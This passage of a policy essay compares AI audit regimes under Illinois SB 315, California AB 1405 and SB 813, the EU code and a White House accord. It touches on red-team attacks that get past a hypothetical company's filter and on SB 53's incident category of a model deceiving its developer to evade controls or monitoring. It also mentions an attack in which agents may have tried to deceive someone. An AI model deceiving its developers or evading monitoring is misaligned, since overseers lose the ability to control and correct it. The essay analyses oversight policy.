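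A European evaluator tests the model, whereas an Illinois auditor checks the company. At Larkfield, the evaluator would attack the filter and might well find that repeated attempts get past it. The auditor would confirm that the filter had blocked more than 95% of requests in the company's trial. The evaluator's result is far more informative about the danger, but the auditor is more likely to notice that Larkfield skipped a step or overruled its safety chief. A law that required both would cover much more of what an internal review involves.

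Even in Europe, the company, not the evaluator, decides whether the risk is acceptable. It applies its own criteria, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office. The code requires the company to write down and defend those criteria, so officials can reject them. California and Illinois only require a developer to describe its approach.

### Registered auditors and designated verifiers

Auditors in Illinois will need expertise, but the law creates no body to check that they have it. California took up that question in two laws it enacted on 9 September 2026.

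AB 1405 sets up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor must publish a standard operating procedure, state which standards it applies, and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. Its report must list whatever it couldn't assess and any serious gaps in its access. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to respond.

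The law bars auditors from evaluating their own work. It also bars anyone from auditing an employer they left less than 12 months earlier, if they had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit. It is less strict about auditors taking jobs with companies they have audited. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months, but the enacted version only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

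Under the definition of a covered audit, an organisation that checked whether Anthropic had followed its SB 53 framework would probably have to register. METR might not have to register to review Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage is very low, because it would be assessing the strength of an argument rather than controls that state law requires. California may end up regulating those who check compliance while letting anyone make the harder judgement of whether a safety argument is adequate.

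SB 813 is closer to adequate. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing methods to measure them. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks and metrics, and the agency considers their staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing these auditors, and cybersecurity lapses are among the grounds it must consider. That would make incidents like the two METR disclosed in August a matter for a regulator.

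The three laws fit together only loosely:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire the judge? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| What the judge assesses | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | Controls needed to comply with state law | Risks from AI systems |
| Criteria for the assessment | Generally accepted auditing standards | Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | Whatever metrics and methods the applicant proposes and the state accepts |
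| Payment by the company | Allowed, if it doesn't depend on the result | Reasonable compensation allowed | Market rates allowed, if payment doesn't depend on the result |
| Start | 2028 | 2029 | Designation criteria due by 2028 |

SB 813 doesn't require anyone to assess AI safety risks, although its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, says in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that California is "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks". Developers don't have to hire a designated organisation, and designation doesn't mean that the state endorses any model the organisation has examined.

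Earlier versions of SB 813 were much stronger. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill first proposed that private bodies, licensed by the attorney general, would certify AI models as safe. If someone later sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. Another version would have created a state commission. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the commission would have written two sets of standards, one for meeting legal requirements and a more demanding one for systems that substantially exceeded them.

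Dropping the presumption was wise, because a company could have used an unreliable certificate against people its model had harmed. The state standards were a bigger loss, because even rough ones would have given auditors something to apply besides a developer's own framework.

### A precedent from boiler inspection

Private inspectors can gain official standing, as Germany's boiler inspectors did. After a steam boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery in 1865, boiler owners in the region formed an association in 1866 to inspect one another's equipment. Similar associations spread, and German states came to accept their inspections in place of official ones. The associations grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars, lifts and industrial plants.

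The owners paid for the inspections, but this didn't ruin the system. One likely reason is that failures were hard to hide. If an association passed unsafe boilers, some of them blew up, and everyone could see whose inspector had signed the papers. If an AI assessor wrongly approves a safeguard against biological weapons, the mistake might go unnoticed for years, and the first failure might be a catastrophe. AI assessors will get much less of this feedback on the dangers that worry people most, although evaluations of agents' everyday misbehaviour could provide some.

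Boiler owners also had a reason to join, because a private inspection spared them an official one. The presumption of reasonable care in the first version of SB 813 would have given AI developers a similar incentive. The enacted version offers them little beyond reputation, so companies that expect a poor verdict have no obvious reason to request a review.

### Assessments as evidence

Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use the audit to argue that it had been careful, while the injured person could use the same report to show that the auditor had already warned about a weakness. This seems appropriate for a young field, since the court can consider an assessor's opinion without having to accept it.

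Courts and agencies can also obtain evidence that informal arbiters can't. The Federal Trade Commission, which has been investigating AI companies, and California, which sued OpenAI in November 2026, have legal powers to demand internal documents and testimony. Without those powers, watchdogs have to infer from a system card what a company's safety staff knew. For investigators, an outside assessment is most useful for deciding which emails to request.

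Under SB 53, the relevant questions are whether a company followed its framework, misled anyone about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, and reported critical safety incidents. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other incidents that count are harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

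A break-in at another company does not meet the legal definition by itself. Whether an event like the Hugging Face attack qualifies could depend on whom the agents were trying to deceive. The outside investigators examined that question, and a watchdog could not have learned the answer from a press release. Companies make the first decision about whether an event qualifies, so this kind of evidence matters even if the state never quotes it.

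Officials will hold some evidence that the public can't see. Developers in California have 15 days to report an incident, and those in Illinois will have 72 hours after they have good reason to believe one has occurred. Both states also require large developers to send officials regular summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The reports and summaries are exempt from public records requests. METR and the scorecard panels will learn about internal use from companies that choose to tell them, and the states may not have the staff to evaluate the summaries they receive. Letting designated assessors read the summaries in confidence would help with both problems.

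### The voluntary course in Washington

Outside review is voluntary under the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, unlike in Illinois, but a company can still learn a great deal from it. The assessors OpenAI invited in support of its commitments under the accord will see unreleased models, which an Illinois auditor might never test. A voluntary arrangement can also change within weeks if its terms turn out to be wrong.

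OpenAI set narrow terms for its assessors, and nobody could order it to widen them. Under voluntary review, the public learns most about companies that are willing to be examined, and those may not be the companies that most need examining.

The accord also can't easily replace the Illinois audit. Illinois lets a developer comply with its Act by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, but only if that document requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A voluntary accord imposes no such requirement. California has a similar provision, but it covers only incident reporting, not audits, which SB 53 doesn't require.

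### Writing an immature practice into law

Opponents of audit laws argue that AI auditing isn't ready. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written hearing summary and so a weak source. Laws are slow to change, so one that required today's methods could force auditors to keep using them after better ones appeared.

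This has already happened to a small extent. SB 53 requires developers to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, as most frameworks did in September 2025. Five months later, Anthropic rewrote its policy to rely less on such thresholds. Illinois copied the requirement in July 2026, but the duty doesn't start until 2028. By then, the law may require companies to keep a kind of framework that the first companies to adopt it have largely abandoned.

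The damage is limited because the laws lock in little of the content. A developer can change its thresholds every year, or publish a brief list of them to meet the legal requirement and use a better method in practice. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and SB 813 requires the state to revise its criteria as technology and practice improve. California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to SB 53's main definitions every year from 2027, but it can't make the changes itself, and its task doesn't include the ten subjects a framework has to cover.

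Leaving the content open keeps a law from locking in a bad standard, but also from imposing a good one. Schwab proposes requiring assessments of whether frameworks are adequate before anyone has agreed on the criteria, and letting officials develop the criteria afterwards. Having to make these assessments would help assessors learn faster.

Her approach would work if the law required assessors to give reasons instead of a verdict. An assessor can report that Larkfield's evidence covers single requests but not repeated ones, and a reader can check that reasoning without an official standard. A legal duty to declare the framework adequate or inadequate would be much riskier, because two competent assessors might disagree and Larkfield would hire the more lenient one.

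### Whose rules become law

If a statute turns company practice into law, the companies that shaped the practice may in effect have written the statute's requirements. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. They already had frameworks, safety staff and relationships with assessors, so the new duties would cost them less than they would cost a competitor without them. The working groups that California convenes under SB 813 must include engineers from competing AI companies.

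The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the policy organisation Fathom as the source of that bill. Support from companies doesn't show that they drafted a law, since they might have supported it because they wanted one set of rules for everybody.

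People connected with Encode, a small advocacy group, have helped to make the law, grade the companies it covers and interpret one company's compliance. Encode's founder sits on the panel that grades companies for the AI Safety Index, and its general counsel publicly agreed that OpenAI had broken its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex. None of this is improper, since advocacy groups exist to do such things and Encode has no power to decide a case. But the law, the scorecard and the legal opinion aren't independent of one another, even when they agree.

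The laws also contain duties that companies had not generally taken on voluntarily. A developer in California can now be penalized for a misleading claim about its own framework, and a large developer in Illinois will have to let in an auditor even in a bad year. Industry influence is strongest in the frameworks, where each company decides what it will promise. Larkfield can lower its own filter target without lobbying anyone in Sacramento, and the state will then enforce the new target.
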